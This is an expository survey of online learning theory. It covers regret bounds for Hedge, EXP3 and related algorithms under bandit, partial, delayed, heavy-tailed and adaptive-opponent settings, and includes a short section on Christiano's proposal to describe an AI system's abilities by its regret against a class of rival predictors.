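The logarithms matter at realistic lengths. For 10,000 rounds, (ln T)² is about 85, nearly as large as √T, which is 100. With 10 policies, √(T ln N) × (ln T)² is about 12,900, which is more than the agent could lose. The bound on regret against the best policy is useful at this length only if its unstated constant is well below 1. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could avoid the extra logarithms.

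They also tested COMPASS-Hedge on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. It stayed close to a fund that tracks the index, while ordinary Hedge fell well behind the fund. The test covered one market over one decade, so it is only modest evidence about other settings.

According to the main theorem, the bound against the baseline holds in every environment, but the bound against the best policy requires a limit on how strongly the world reacts to the agent. The limit applies to the largest difference that a different history could make to any policy's expected loss in each round. Over any n consecutive rounds, these differences may add up to at most a constant times √n. If the constant is 1, they average at most 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds. The world may still react to events from long ago, and the bound doesn't require the kind of noise that makes thresholds learnable when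 questions are blurred. If the total reaction instead grows like n^γ, with γ between ½ and 1, the regret bound against the best policy grows roughly like T^γ.

### Describing an AI system by its rivals

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed using a class of rivals to specify what an AI system can do. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* explains the idea for systems that make predictions. Researchers may want to argue that they could build something safe with an AI that predicted well. To make "predicted well" precise, Christiano picks a class of predictors and assumes that the system has low regret against it on any sequence. If the class contains every strategy that a living human could carry out, the system predicts at least as well as any human.

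Christiano prefers this to a statistical guarantee because the cases a system handles after training usually come from a different distribution. He admits that the approach is crude and that it describes performance poorly even for algorithms designed to have such a guarantee.

One weakness is that low total regret allows badly timed mistakes. Suppose a system predicts some trivial detail much better than any human can. It could then get every important prediction wrong and still match the best human in total. To rule this out, Christiano would add rivals that use the system itself, such as a person who consults it but relies on ordinary human judgment for important decisions. Arbital calls this solution unsatisfying.

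The guarantee also depends on feedback. A developer might train a system on questions with known answers and then ask it questions that nobody can answer. Several models may fit the training answers equally well, and the bound gives no reason to expect the system to use the right one. Christiano is skeptical of safety proposals that rely on this kind of generalization.

Another objection is that matching a class of rivals does not ensure good performance, because every member of the class may be bad at the task. Christiano agrees that someone must argue separately that the class contains a good member. He suggests that researchers can support that argument by testing the system on concrete tasks in advance. They can also assume that the system is capable enough to have a large effect on the world, and then try to show that the tasks needed to make it safe are not much harder.

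Even with a good class, the bound permits long runs of failure. If a system's regret so far is 1,000 below the limit, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without breaking the guarantee. Christiano replies that good average performance is enough for some purposes, such as repeatedly checking whether another model is robust. If the checker fails 10% of the time, that does not mean the other model fails on 10% of its inputs. But he accepts that a system may perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until it receives corrective data, and that a catastrophic failure will usually leave no chance to provide any.

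## What if outcomes are hidden, late or extreme?

The proof of Hedge's guarantee assumes that the agent sees every policy's loss at the end of each round and knows the range of possible losses. In practice, a website that shows a visitor one advertisement never learns whether she would have clicked on another. Results can also take months to arrive, and a trading strategy can lose more in one day than in the previous ten years.

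### Seeing only the loss of your own action

Under *bandit feedback*, the agent sees only the loss of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine she plays. Suppose the agent has K actions and wants to do as well as the best single action.

To run Hedge, the agent has to estimate the losses it did not see. If it took action a with probability p(a), its estimates for the round are:

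- for a, the observed loss divided by p(a);
- for every other action, 0.

The estimate for any action is correct on average, because p(a) × (loss / p(a)) + (1 − p(a)) × 0 equals the true loss. For example, if an action has a loss of 0.5 and the agent takes it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 5 when the agent takes the action and 0 otherwise.

Running Hedge on these estimates gives the EXP3 algorithm, which Peter Auer and colleagues introduced. Their version also took a random action now and then, but later work showed that this was unnecessary.

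The estimates can be far larger than 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies. The inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 still does, and it gives

estimated regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) × (sum over all rounds of the weighted average of the squared estimates).

In each round, action a adds p(a) × (loss / p(a))² to the last sum if the agent takes it, which happens with probability p(a). Its average contribution is therefore the squared loss, which is at most 1. All K actions together contribute at most K per round, whereas the limit under full feedback is 1. If the losses don't depend on the agent's earlier actions, the bound carries over to the true losses, because the estimates are correct on average:

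expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

The best η gives a regret bound of **√(2KT ln K)**. Seldin attributes the additional factor of √K to seeing one loss instead of all of them. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) explains that the factor isn't larger because the largest loss estimates are also the least likely to occur.

For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 679, compared with 107 under full feedback. Hidden losses multiply the bound by 3.2, and the cruder inequality multiplies it by another 2.

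No algorithm can avoid the factor of √K. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) proves that for every algorithm, some distribution of losses gives an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20. In the proof, each action's loss is a fair coin toss, except that one action is better on average by an amount of order √(K/T). Any agent takes some action at most T/K times, and the average of that many tosses has a random error of the same order. The agent therefore can't reliably find the better action, and if it fails to take that action in most rounds, its regret is of order T × √(K/T) = √(KT).

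This leaves the growth rates a factor of √(ln K) apart. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck closed this gap in 2009 with an algorithm that replaces Hedge's exponential with a power function.

### Many policies, few actions

Under bandit feedback, the regret bound grows much faster with the number of actions than with the number of policies. Suppose a news site has 10 articles and 1,000 policies that use what it knows about a reader to choose an article. If the agent treated each policy as a separate action, EXP3's regret bound over 10,000 rounds would be 11,754, which is more than the agent could lose in total.

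EXP4 avoids this by updating every policy that recommended the article the agent showed. Let P(a) be the total probability of the policies that recommend action a. If the agent takes a, each of those policies gets an estimated loss of (observed loss)/P(a), and all other policies get 0.

Slivkins groups the policies by the action they recommend to show why this helps. The policies recommending a have a total probability of P(a), so their average contribution to the squared estimates is again at most 1. All N policies therefore contribute at most K per round, and

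**expected regret ≤ √(2KT ln N).**

For the news site, this is 1,175. With a million policies, it would be 1,662.

### Between one loss and all of them

An action sometimes reveals the losses of similar actions. If a visitor clicks on an advertisement, she would probably have clicked on others like it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a result by Shie Mannor and Ohad Shamir in which regret depends on the size of the largest set of actions that reveal nothing about each other. With 1,000 advertisements in 10 groups, where each advertisement reveals the losses of its whole group, the regret is about the same as with 10 actions, up to logarithmic factors.

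In other problems, the agent sees all the losses, but only in m of the T rounds. The best possible regret is then of order T√(ln K / m), so seeing a random tenth of the rounds multiplies the regret by about √10. The agent should decide at random when to look, so that an opponent can't save the large losses for rounds when it isn't looking.

Information can be much more valuable when it arrives before the agent acts. In *Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes*, Di Gregorio, Gupta and colleagues (2026) let an agent with full feedback learn in advance, in k rounds, which of two policies will lose less. In those rounds, the agent draws both policies using Hedge's probabilities and follows the better one. This lowers its expected loss by at least the variance of the policies' losses, and that variance is also the main source of Hedge's regret.

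Once the number of comparisons k exceeds √(T ln N), the regret falls to order (T ln N)/k. With 10 policies and 10,000 rounds, 1,000 comparisons lower the bound from about 152 to 23, ignoring constants. This requires the opponent to set each round's losses without knowing whether the agent will make a comparison in that round. Otherwise, the opponent could make all losses equal whenever the agent makes one. Under bandit feedback, the worst-case regret remains of order √(T − k), even if the agent learns the best action in advance in k of the rounds.

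### When the agent can't see even its own loss

An agent may see only a signal related to its loss. For example, an online shop that sets a price sees whether the customer buys, but not how much she would have paid. *Partial monitoring* is the general theory of such games. A finite game has two tables, which give the loss and the signal for each action and outcome. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) treats full and bandit feedback as special cases of partial monitoring.

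*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completes a classification of these games into four types. Call two actions neighbors if a small change in how often each outcome occurs can change the best action from one to the other. The agent has to find out which neighbor is better, and the best possible regret depends on what it must do to find out:

| Best possible regret | How the agent can compare neighbors |
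|---|---|
| 0 | It doesn't need to, because one action is best whatever happens |
| Order √T | By taking those actions, or others that are equally good when the two are tied |
| Order T^(2/3) | Only by taking some worse action |
| Order T | Not at all for some pair |

Earlier bounds for the √T type included an extra logarithm of T, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removes. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) calls the last type "hopeless" and gives the example of two actions that always produce the same signal. Herrmann's novice is in the same position because the novice can't check either mathematician's answer.

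A spam filter can illustrate the T^(2/3) type. For each email, it predicts "spam" or "not spam" and never learns whether it was right. It can instead ask a person, which always reveals the answer but costs 1, the same as a mistake. Suppose it asks in a random fraction q of the rounds and runs Hedge on the answers, dividing each loss by q. The squared estimates then average at most 1/q per round, and asking adds at most qT to the total loss, so

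expected regret ≤ qT + √(2T ln 2 / q).

Over 10,000 emails, the best q is about 3.3%, so the filter asks about 326 times, and its regret is at most 978. If the game is eight times as long, the bound is four times as large, whereas a bound of order √T would be only 2.8 times as large. The filter can't learn with less regret, because asking is never the best action, however much it has already learned. A gambler, by contrast, learns about her best machines while she plays them.

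The classification extends beyond finite games. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) finds the same growth rates, up to logarithmic factors, when losses and signals are linear functions of a hidden vector.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose the agent sees all the losses, but each round's losses arrive τ rounds later than usual. It can run τ + 1 copies of Hedge in rotation, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn. Each copy plays T/(τ + 1) rounds, and adding up their bounds gives

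regret ≤ √((τ + 1) T ln N / 2).

With 10 policies, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 24 rounds, the bound rises from 107 to 536. Even though no copy learns from the others, this bound can't be improved much when N and T are large, because an opponent can force nearly as much regret on any agent. For each block of τ + 1 rounds, the opponent tosses one coin per policy and repeats the resulting losses in every round of the block. The agent has to play the whole block before it sees any of these losses, so the game is like one with T/(τ + 1) rounds and losses τ + 1 times as large.

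Delay does much less harm if the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, because old results are then as informative as new ones. Joulani, György and Szepesvári found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) that delay multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the losses but only adds to it when they are random. For a fixed delay of τ rounds, *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives regret over T rounds of order √(τT) in the adversarial case and √T + τ in the random case.

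Later results show that delay also adds to regret, rather than multiplying it, under bandit feedback against an adversary, though the added term grows with the length of the game. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the best possible regret with K actions and T rounds is of order √(KT) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays, which may differ between rounds. With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 24 in every round, this is 316 + 490 = 806, ignoring constants. If the delay instead multiplied the 316 by √25, the regret would be 1,581.

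### Delays without limit

The bound for a fixed delay becomes useless if the delay is about as long as the game, because √(τT) is then of order T. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies delays that keep growing. The motivating problem is to use the results of small computations to predict the results of computations too large to run. By the time a learner can check one prediction, it has made many more about larger computations.

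In the counterexample, forecasters predict one fair coin flip for 1 round, a second flip for 10 rounds, a third for 100, and so on. Nobody sees the result of a flip until its last round is over. The penalty is the squared error, so the best forecast is always 50%, which loses ¼ per round.

Two gamblers now join the pool, one always certain of heads and the other of tails. After five coins, 11,111 rounds have passed, 10,000 of them on the fifth coin. If that coin landed heads, the heads gambler has lost at most 1,111, while the 50% forecaster has lost 2,778. The best possible forecaster therefore has a regret of at least 15% of the rounds so far. If the coin landed tails, the same is true against the tails gambler.

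This repeats with every new coin, so the average regret never approaches zero. No other forecaster can avoid this, since keeping regret low would require leaning towards the correct side of every coin. Fair coins and late feedback are enough to cause it, so the opponent doesn't need to pick the outcomes.

Giving later rounds less weight would stop these gamblers, but any fixed discount fails in an environment that repeats its coins often enough. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp, instead compares each pair of forecasters only on selected rounds where the two clearly disagree. It waits for each selected round's outcome before selecting another, so each coin in the example counts only once. On each coin, a gambler loses ½ on average and the 50% forecaster loses ¼, so the gamblers fall behind. EvOp follows the forecaster that does best in its worst comparison, with a small penalty for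 forecasters further down the list.

The pool of forecasters can be infinite, and each forecaster may predict on only some rounds. If a forecaster gives the best possible predictions on some infinite subsequence of rounds, and the outcomes of those rounds all eventually arrive, EvOp's loss on those rounds converges to that forecaster's loss. The proof assumes that the loss curves like squared error and that the environment draws outcomes from some probability distribution.

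This guarantee is much weaker than Hedge's. If the pool contains only good but imperfect forecasters, the theorem doesn't guarantee that EvOp will match the best of them. Convergence can also be slow. In the coin example, twenty comparisons take about 10^19 rounds. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their time bounds "weak" is an understatement, and they don't consider EvOp a practical algorithm.

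### Losses of unknown size

If losses lie between 0 and B instead of 0 and 1, the agent can divide them all by B before running Hedge. Its regret in the original units is then at most

B × √(T ln N / 2).

A wrong guess about B can greatly increase regret. On the alternating sequence on which following the leader fails, Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds was about 30 with η = 0.0235. If every loss becomes 100 times larger and the agent divides η by 100, its regret rises to about 3,000. If it leaves η unchanged, its regret is about 264,000, because it now puts 76% of its probability on the leader just before the leader incurs a loss.

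An algorithm such as AdaHedge can adjust to the range of losses as it goes, but no algorithm can guarantee a finite bound on regret if losses have no limit. Suppose there is one round with two policies, and a fair coin decides which policy loses B while the other loses nothing. Every agent loses B/2 on average, so its expected regret is B/2, and the opponent can make B as large as it likes.

### Heavy tails

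Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, allow losses of any size but assume that extreme ones are rare. For some ε between 0 and 1 (1 included), and some finite θ, each policy's loss must satisfy

average of |loss|^(1+ε) ≤ θ

in every round, given everything that has happened before. An opponent may otherwise choose the distributions freely. With ε = 1, the losses have a limited mean square. With a smaller ε, their variance can be infinite. Shibukawa and Ito point to asset returns, electricity prices and network traffic as heavy-tailed data.

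They compare the agent with the policy that has the lowest expected total loss, so a policy that merely got lucky doesn't raise the standard. Under full feedback, they prove that the best possible regret is of order

**(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln N)^(ε/(1+ε)).**

For θ = 1, 10 policies and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives these values, without its unknown constant factor:

| ε | Growth with T | Value |
|---|---|---|
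| 1 | T^(1/2) | 152 |
| 1/2 | T^(2/3) | 613 |
| 1/4 | T^(4/5) | 1,873 |

Regret is still sublinear in T for every allowed ε, but it can grow almost as fast as T when ε is small. The number of policies affects regret even less than in the ordinary game.

The lower bound comes from a game in which one hidden policy never loses anything. In each round, every other policy has a small probability q of losing a large amount B. The agent cannot tell the perfect policy from the others that have not yet had a loss, and it takes about (ln N)/q rounds for nearly all of them to have one. Until then, the agent loses about qB per round, or about B ln N in total.

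The opponent chooses q so that this takes the whole game, and makes B as large as θ allows. For ε = ½ in the table, B is about 266 and q is about 1 in 4,300. The calculation counts one loss of 266 the same as 266 losses of 1, which makes sense only if the agent can survive the single large loss.

Shibukawa and Ito's algorithm matches this rate without being given ε, θ or T. It keeps a running scale for each policy and ignores any difference between the agent's loss and the policy's that exceeds this scale. A small difference x raises the scale s in proportion to x²/s, but a large one raises it only in proportion to |x|.

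An earlier method by Moulin and colleagues (2025) also ignored extreme differences but added their squares to its scale, so a single disaster could make the agent too cautious for a long time. That method is optimal for ε = 1, but for ε = ½ its regret has an extra factor that grows roughly like N^(1/6).

A second algorithm does better when one policy leads the rest by an average of Δ per round. Its regret is then of order (θ/Δ)^(1/ε) × ln(NT), and its worst-case bound is only slightly weaker than the first algorithm's. With θ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the factor before the logarithm is 10 for ε = 1 and 100 for ε = ½. A third algorithm, which needs ε and θ as inputs, replaces ln(NT) with ln N. Nobody knows whether an algorithm without those inputs can avoid the dependence on T.

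Not knowing how heavy the tails are is a bigger problem under bandit feedback. Shibukawa and Ito cite a 2024 proof by Genalti and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no bandit algorithm can match the best possible rate if it doesn't know both ε and θ.

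## What if the world responds to what the agent does?

A driver's choice of route has almost no effect on future traffic, but an airline's prices can change what its competitors charge. De Farias and Megiddo use this contrast in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* to explain why some decisions involve control as well as prediction. Hedge's bound still holds for the airline, but it compares the airline's results with those of alternatives in a market that the airline's prices helped to create.

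### Two kinds of regret

Let fₜ(x₁, ..., xₜ) be the loss in round t if the agent's actions up to then were x₁, ..., xₜ. Write X₁, ..., Xₜ for the actions the agent really took. Over T rounds,

ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, ..., Xₜ) − (smallest Σ fₜ(X₁, ..., Xₜ₋₁, y) for any one action y)

policy regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, ..., Xₜ) − (smallest Σ fₜ(y, ..., y) for any one action y)

The first sum is the same in both lines. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the second sum in ordinary regret describes an impossible situation where the agent plays y but the opponent reacts to the agent's original actions. In policy regret, the opponent reacts to y. The two definitions are equivalent if the opponent is oblivious.

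An agent can even keep its ordinary regret low by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose one action always leads to a loss of 1 in the next round, whatever the agent does in that round. An agent that keeps taking this action loses 1 in almost every round, but every other action would have lost 1 in those rounds too. So its ordinary regret stops growing, even though the agent has learned nothing about which actions are good.

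### When the first action decides everything

No agent can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who knows the agent's algorithm and never forgives one particular opening move:

1. Let y be an action that the agent takes in the first round with some positive probability p.
2. The opponent sets all losses in the first round to 0. From the second round on, every action loses 1 if the agent started with y, and every action loses 0 if it didn't.
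3. The agent's expected total loss is p(T − 1). If it had taken any other action throughout, it would have lost nothing, so its policy regret is p(T − 1).
4. All actions have the same loss in every round, so the agent's ordinary regret is zero.

With K actions, the agent must choose at least one with probability 1/K or more in the first round, so the opponent can force a policy regret of at least (T − 1)/K over T rounds. Randomizing reduces the regret but can't make it sublinear in T. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the opponent can force a policy regret of about 5,000.

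Opponents can also defeat a specific algorithm without settling the game in the first round. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that repeats the calculations of EXP3, the bandit version of Hedge, and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. With two actions, one of which has probability p, EXP3's expected loss in a round is p² + (1 − p)². This is never less than ½, so its expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 5,000.

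An agent that always took the first action would lose much less. EXP3 estimates a loss by dividing it by the action's probability, and the two are equal here, so the estimate is always 1. The opponent's copy of EXP3 would multiply the first action's weight by exp(−η) after every round, and the action's loss would soon approach zero. With η tuned for 10,000 rounds, the agent's losses would total about 84. EXP3's policy regret is therefore more than 4,900, while its expected ordinary regret stays within the usual bound of 167.

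### Playing in blocks

Sublinear policy regret is possible if the opponent is *m-memory-bounded*, meaning that each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt any bandit algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret to this setting. The agent divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. It repeats one action throughout each block, then gives the algorithm the block's average loss as the loss for a single round.

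Let R(J) be the algorithm's bound on ordinary regret over J rounds. The bound on policy regret has three parts:

1. The algorithm plays T/τ blocks, so its regret measured in block averages is at most R(T/τ). Each average covers τ rounds, so in the original losses this is τR(T/τ).
2. The algorithm's regret compares the agent with an action y that takes over at the start of a block, after the agent's real history. From round m + 1 of the block, only y can affect the losses, so they are what they would have been if the agent had always played y. In each of the first m rounds, the difference is at most 1. Over all the blocks, this adds at most Tm/τ.
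3. If the blocks don't fit exactly into T rounds, fewer than τ rounds are left over, and the regret on them is at most τ.

Therefore

**policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.**

Longer blocks reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer rounds to learn from. If R(J) is C√J, the first term is C√(τT). The best block length then grows like T^(1/3), and policy regret is of order T^(2/3).

For 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and m = 1, EXP3 with blocks of 10 rounds has a bound of 2,146 + 1,000 + 10 = 3,156, compared with its bound of 679 on ordinary regret. The agent can choose the block length without knowing m, but the guarantee applies only if the blocks are longer than m. A long memory also makes the bound useless in a short game. With m = 100, even the best block length gives a bound of about 14,800, which is more than the agent could lose in 10,000 rounds.

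### Paying to switch

The simplest case of m = 1 is a fee for changing actions, such as a broker's commission. Suppose each switch adds 1 to the loss and the losses are otherwise fixed in advance.

Under full feedback, an agent that follows the perturbed leader with a single set of random bonuses switches policies at most ηT times on average. Adding the penalties for these switches to the earlier bound gives (ln N)/η + 2ηT, or 2√(2T ln N) with the best η. For 10 policies and 10,000 rounds, the penalties raise the bound from 303 to 429.

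Under bandit feedback, the fees change the growth rate. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves this with two actions. The first action's loss follows a random walk, moving up or down by a random amount each round. The second action's loss is either always T^(−1/3) higher than the first's or always T^(−1/3) lower. An agent that stays with one action sees only a random walk, so it can learn which action is better only by switching.

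In a game of T = 1,000,000 rounds, the gap between the two actions' average losses per round is 0.01, and the agent needs on the order of 10,000 switches to detect it. If it makes them, the switching fees add on the order of 10,000 to its loss. If it makes far fewer, it is likely to choose the worse action about half the time, which also adds on the order of 10,000. Either way, the regret is at least of order T^(2/3).

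The losses in this proof can drift outside the range from 0 to 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proves the same lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, for losses that stay within that range.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show that a memory of two rounds forces the T^(2/3) rate under full feedback. To see how this can happen, suppose the opponent charges the agent one round late, so that the loss in each round depends only on the two previous actions. All current actions then have the same loss, and seeing them all tells the agent no more than bandit feedback would. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rates are:

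| How losses depend on past actions | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | √T | √T |
| Through a fee for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Through the last m actions, with m fixed and at least 2 | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Through the whole history | T | T |

Like delays, penalties for switching actions do little harm if the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Even under bandit feedback, the agent can then try each action for a long stretch and needs to switch only on the order of log log T times. Its regret is only slightly above order √T.

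Blocks turn out to be slightly wasteful when switching is costly. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, gives a proof that for K actions the best possible rate is

K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (ln(2 + T/K))^(2/3),

or T if that is smaller. With two actions and 1,000,000 rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6, ignoring constants.

Gan's agent switches at random moments within each block and gives more weight to the losses just before and after a switch. When losses drift together, these are the easiest to compare because the drift has had little time to change them. The agent also makes short detours to other actions, more often after large losses, so an unlucky choice doesn't have to last the whole block.

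### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a version with these payoffs for the agent, where higher is better:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

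The agent gets at least 0.2 more in each round by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Each round of cooperation therefore adds at least 0.2 to its ordinary regret against the policy "always defect". Hedge's regret bound for two policies over 10,000 rounds is about 59, so the agent can cooperate in at most about 294 rounds on average.

Suppose the opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move. Over 10,000 rounds, the two constant policies have these results:

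| Agent | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Always defects | 2,001 | 0 | 3,999 |

When both players keep their ordinary regret low, they defect in almost every round and get about 0.2 each. If both play tit-for-tat, they get 0.6 each, but each has an ordinary regret of 0.4 per round.

An agent facing tit-for-tat can't keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. To keep its ordinary regret sublinear, it must defect almost always, and the opponent then does the same. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states more generally that, against some opponents, sublinear regret of either kind implies linear regret of the other.

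They also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use algorithms such as Hedge, whose probabilities barely depend on the last few rounds. Their measure of policy regret counts the opponent's reaction only to the agent's last m actions. This result doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an opponent running Hedge soon defects whatever the agent does, so the agent gives up almost nothing by defecting too.

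Playing in blocks is effective against tit-for-tat, which responds only to the agent's previous move. After a block of cooperation, the agent earns 6 in the next block of 10 rounds by cooperating and 2.8 by defecting. After a block of defection, it earns 5.4 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. An agent that compares whole blocks can therefore learn that cooperation earns more.

### Following one policy for longer and longer

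Blocks of a fixed length are too short for some opponents. De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, let the blocks grow. Their agent plays in phases and follows one policy throughout each phase:

1. In phase i, it picks a policy at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise, it picks the policy with the highest average payoff so far.
2. If this is the nth time it has picked that policy, it follows it for n rounds.
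3. It updates the policy's average, using only payoffs it received while following that policy.

Hedge would instead score every policy by what it would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. Against tit-for-tat, the agent sees over the growing phases that "always cooperate" earns close to 0.6 per round and "always defect" close to 0.2, so it learns to cooperate.

Whatever the opponent does, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least as high as the average each policy earned in the rounds when the agent followed it. This guarantee is weaker than low policy regret, because a policy might have earned more if the agent had followed it from the start.

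To get the stronger result, de Farias and Megiddo assume that the opponent is *flexible*. This means that each policy has a fixed value, and if the agent follows the policy for the next s rounds, its average payoff comes close to that value, whatever has happened so far. The expected error is at most c/s^a, for some constants c and a > ¼. The agent's long-run average payoff is then at least as high as the best policy's value.

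Tit-for-tat meets this condition because it responds only to the agent's previous move. An opponent can also qualify without forgetting everything after m rounds. For example, if the opponent and the policy each have finitely many internal states, the opponent qualifies if the pair eventually reaches the same set of recurring states from any starting point.

Matching Pennies shows what can go wrong without flexibility. Each player picks heads or tails, and the agent wins if the choices differ. Suppose the opponent plays at random for 20 rounds. If the agent's moves in those rounds match a secret sequence, the opponent then plays tails forever. Otherwise it keeps playing at random. The policy that plays the secret sequence and then always heads wins every round after the twentieth. An agent that doesn't know the sequence has at best about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, and it gets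 only one try.

In their paper on exploration, de Farias and Megiddo weaken the flexibility assumption. They define a policy's value as the highest long-run average payoff it can secure whatever the history. A policy may do better after some histories, so its payoff no longer has to approach a single number. But this lowers the standard the agent is measured against. For example, the winning policy in Matching Pennies has a value of zero, because after a wrong opening it can at best break even.

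The same paper shows that exploring with probability 1/i in phase i makes learning extremely slow. The agent explores only about 14 times in the first million phases, and the number of phases needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of policies. If the agent explores with probability 1/√i instead, it explores about 2,000 times in a million phases, and the number of phases needed grows only polynomially.

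An agent that explores at a constant rate can notice later changes in the environment, but its average reward stays slightly below the best policy's value. Exploring only at the start gives a better bound if the environment doesn't change, but the agent can't adapt if it does.

### Policies that change the state of the world

Past actions often matter because they change the agent's situation, such as how much stock a warehouse holds. A *Markov decision process* represents this situation as a state. The current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies an action for every state, so with 10 states and two actions there are 1,024 policies.

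In 2009, Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour studied these processes with losses that an adversary can choose. They assumed that the agent sees the losses in every state, including those it didn't visit, as Arora and colleagues note.

Suppose the agent also knows how actions change the state, and the adversary fixes the losses in advance. The agent can then calculate how much it would have lost by following each policy from the start, without trying any of them. But when it switches to a new policy, it may not be in the state that policy would have reached.

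This matters little if the process *mixes* quickly, meaning that the starting state soon stops affecting where the agent is. Suppose two copies of the process follow the same policy from different states, and the largest difference between their probabilities of being in any given set of states is multiplied by at most ρ < 1 each round. After the agent switches policies, starting in the wrong state then adds at most 1 to its loss in the first round, ρ in the second, ρ² in the third, and so on. The effect of past actions therefore adds at most 1/(1 − ρ) to the agent's loss per switch.

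If the agent follows the perturbed leader with one set of bonuses, it switches at most ηT times on average, and so

policy regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT + ηT/(1 − ρ).

For 1,024 policies, 10,000 rounds and the best η, the bound is 912 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.99, the loss from a switch can reach 100, and the bound rises to about 5,300.

### Opponents that respond to the whole game

In a repeated game, an opponent with a short memory can still react to something that happened long ago. For example, an opponent might defect whenever either player defected in the previous round. It needs to remember only one round, but a single defection by the agent makes it defect forever, because it reacts to its own last move. Liu and colleagues prove that when players' moves can carry information forward like this, sublinear regret can be impossible even if strategies depend only on the previous round.

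They measure the agent against strategies that can respond to the opponent and change during the game, rather than against constant actions. They prove that sublinear regret then requires two conditions:

- The strategies in the comparison can't change too quickly. The total amount by which each one changes must itself be sublinear.
- Neither these strategies nor the opponent's can treat every past history differently.

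For their algorithms, Liu and colleagues replace the second condition with a more precise one. If two histories end with the same L rounds, the probability of any action after one history can be at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, for some γ below 1. With γ = ½, changing only what happened more than nine rounds ago can raise an action's probability by at most about 0.1%.

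Strict tit-for-tat doesn't meet this condition, because the agent's last move can change the opponent's probability of defecting from 0 to 1. An opponent who copies the agent's last move 90% of the time meets it with γ = 0.9. Occasional random moves also help with the unforgiving opponent by letting it return to cooperation.

These conditions are enough for sublinear regret if the agent can solve difficult optimization problems in every round. Liu and colleagues also give a more practical algorithm, but it requires the opponent to change its strategy slowly. If the total change in the opponent's strategies and the comparison strategies stays fixed, halving the average regret takes roughly 16 times as many rounds.

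Another of their algorithms evaluates changes to the agent's strategy in only one round at a time. They tested it in Stag Hunt, a game where both players get 1 if they hunt a stag together and 0.5 if they both hunt hares. In 10,000 simulations from random starting strategies, they found that the algorithm can steer players towards hunting the stag together. This is modest evidence, because both players used the algorithm and the game has only two actions.

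### Learning how an opponent will react

A *Markov game* combines a changing state with a second player. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies a game divided into T episodes, in which the opponent can react to the policies the agent has used so far, including the current one. If the opponent can remember all of them, policy regret can grow linearly with T.

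Even if the opponent has a short memory, regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode when the opponent's rule for reacting can change between episodes. If the rule is fixed, the agent may still have to try an enormous number of policies, because it may learn nothing about the reaction to one policy from the reaction to another. With 10 states, two actions and five steps per episode, there are 2^50 policies, or about 10^15.

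Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies. The agent can then learn something from each episode about policies it hasn't tried, and it achieves policy regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

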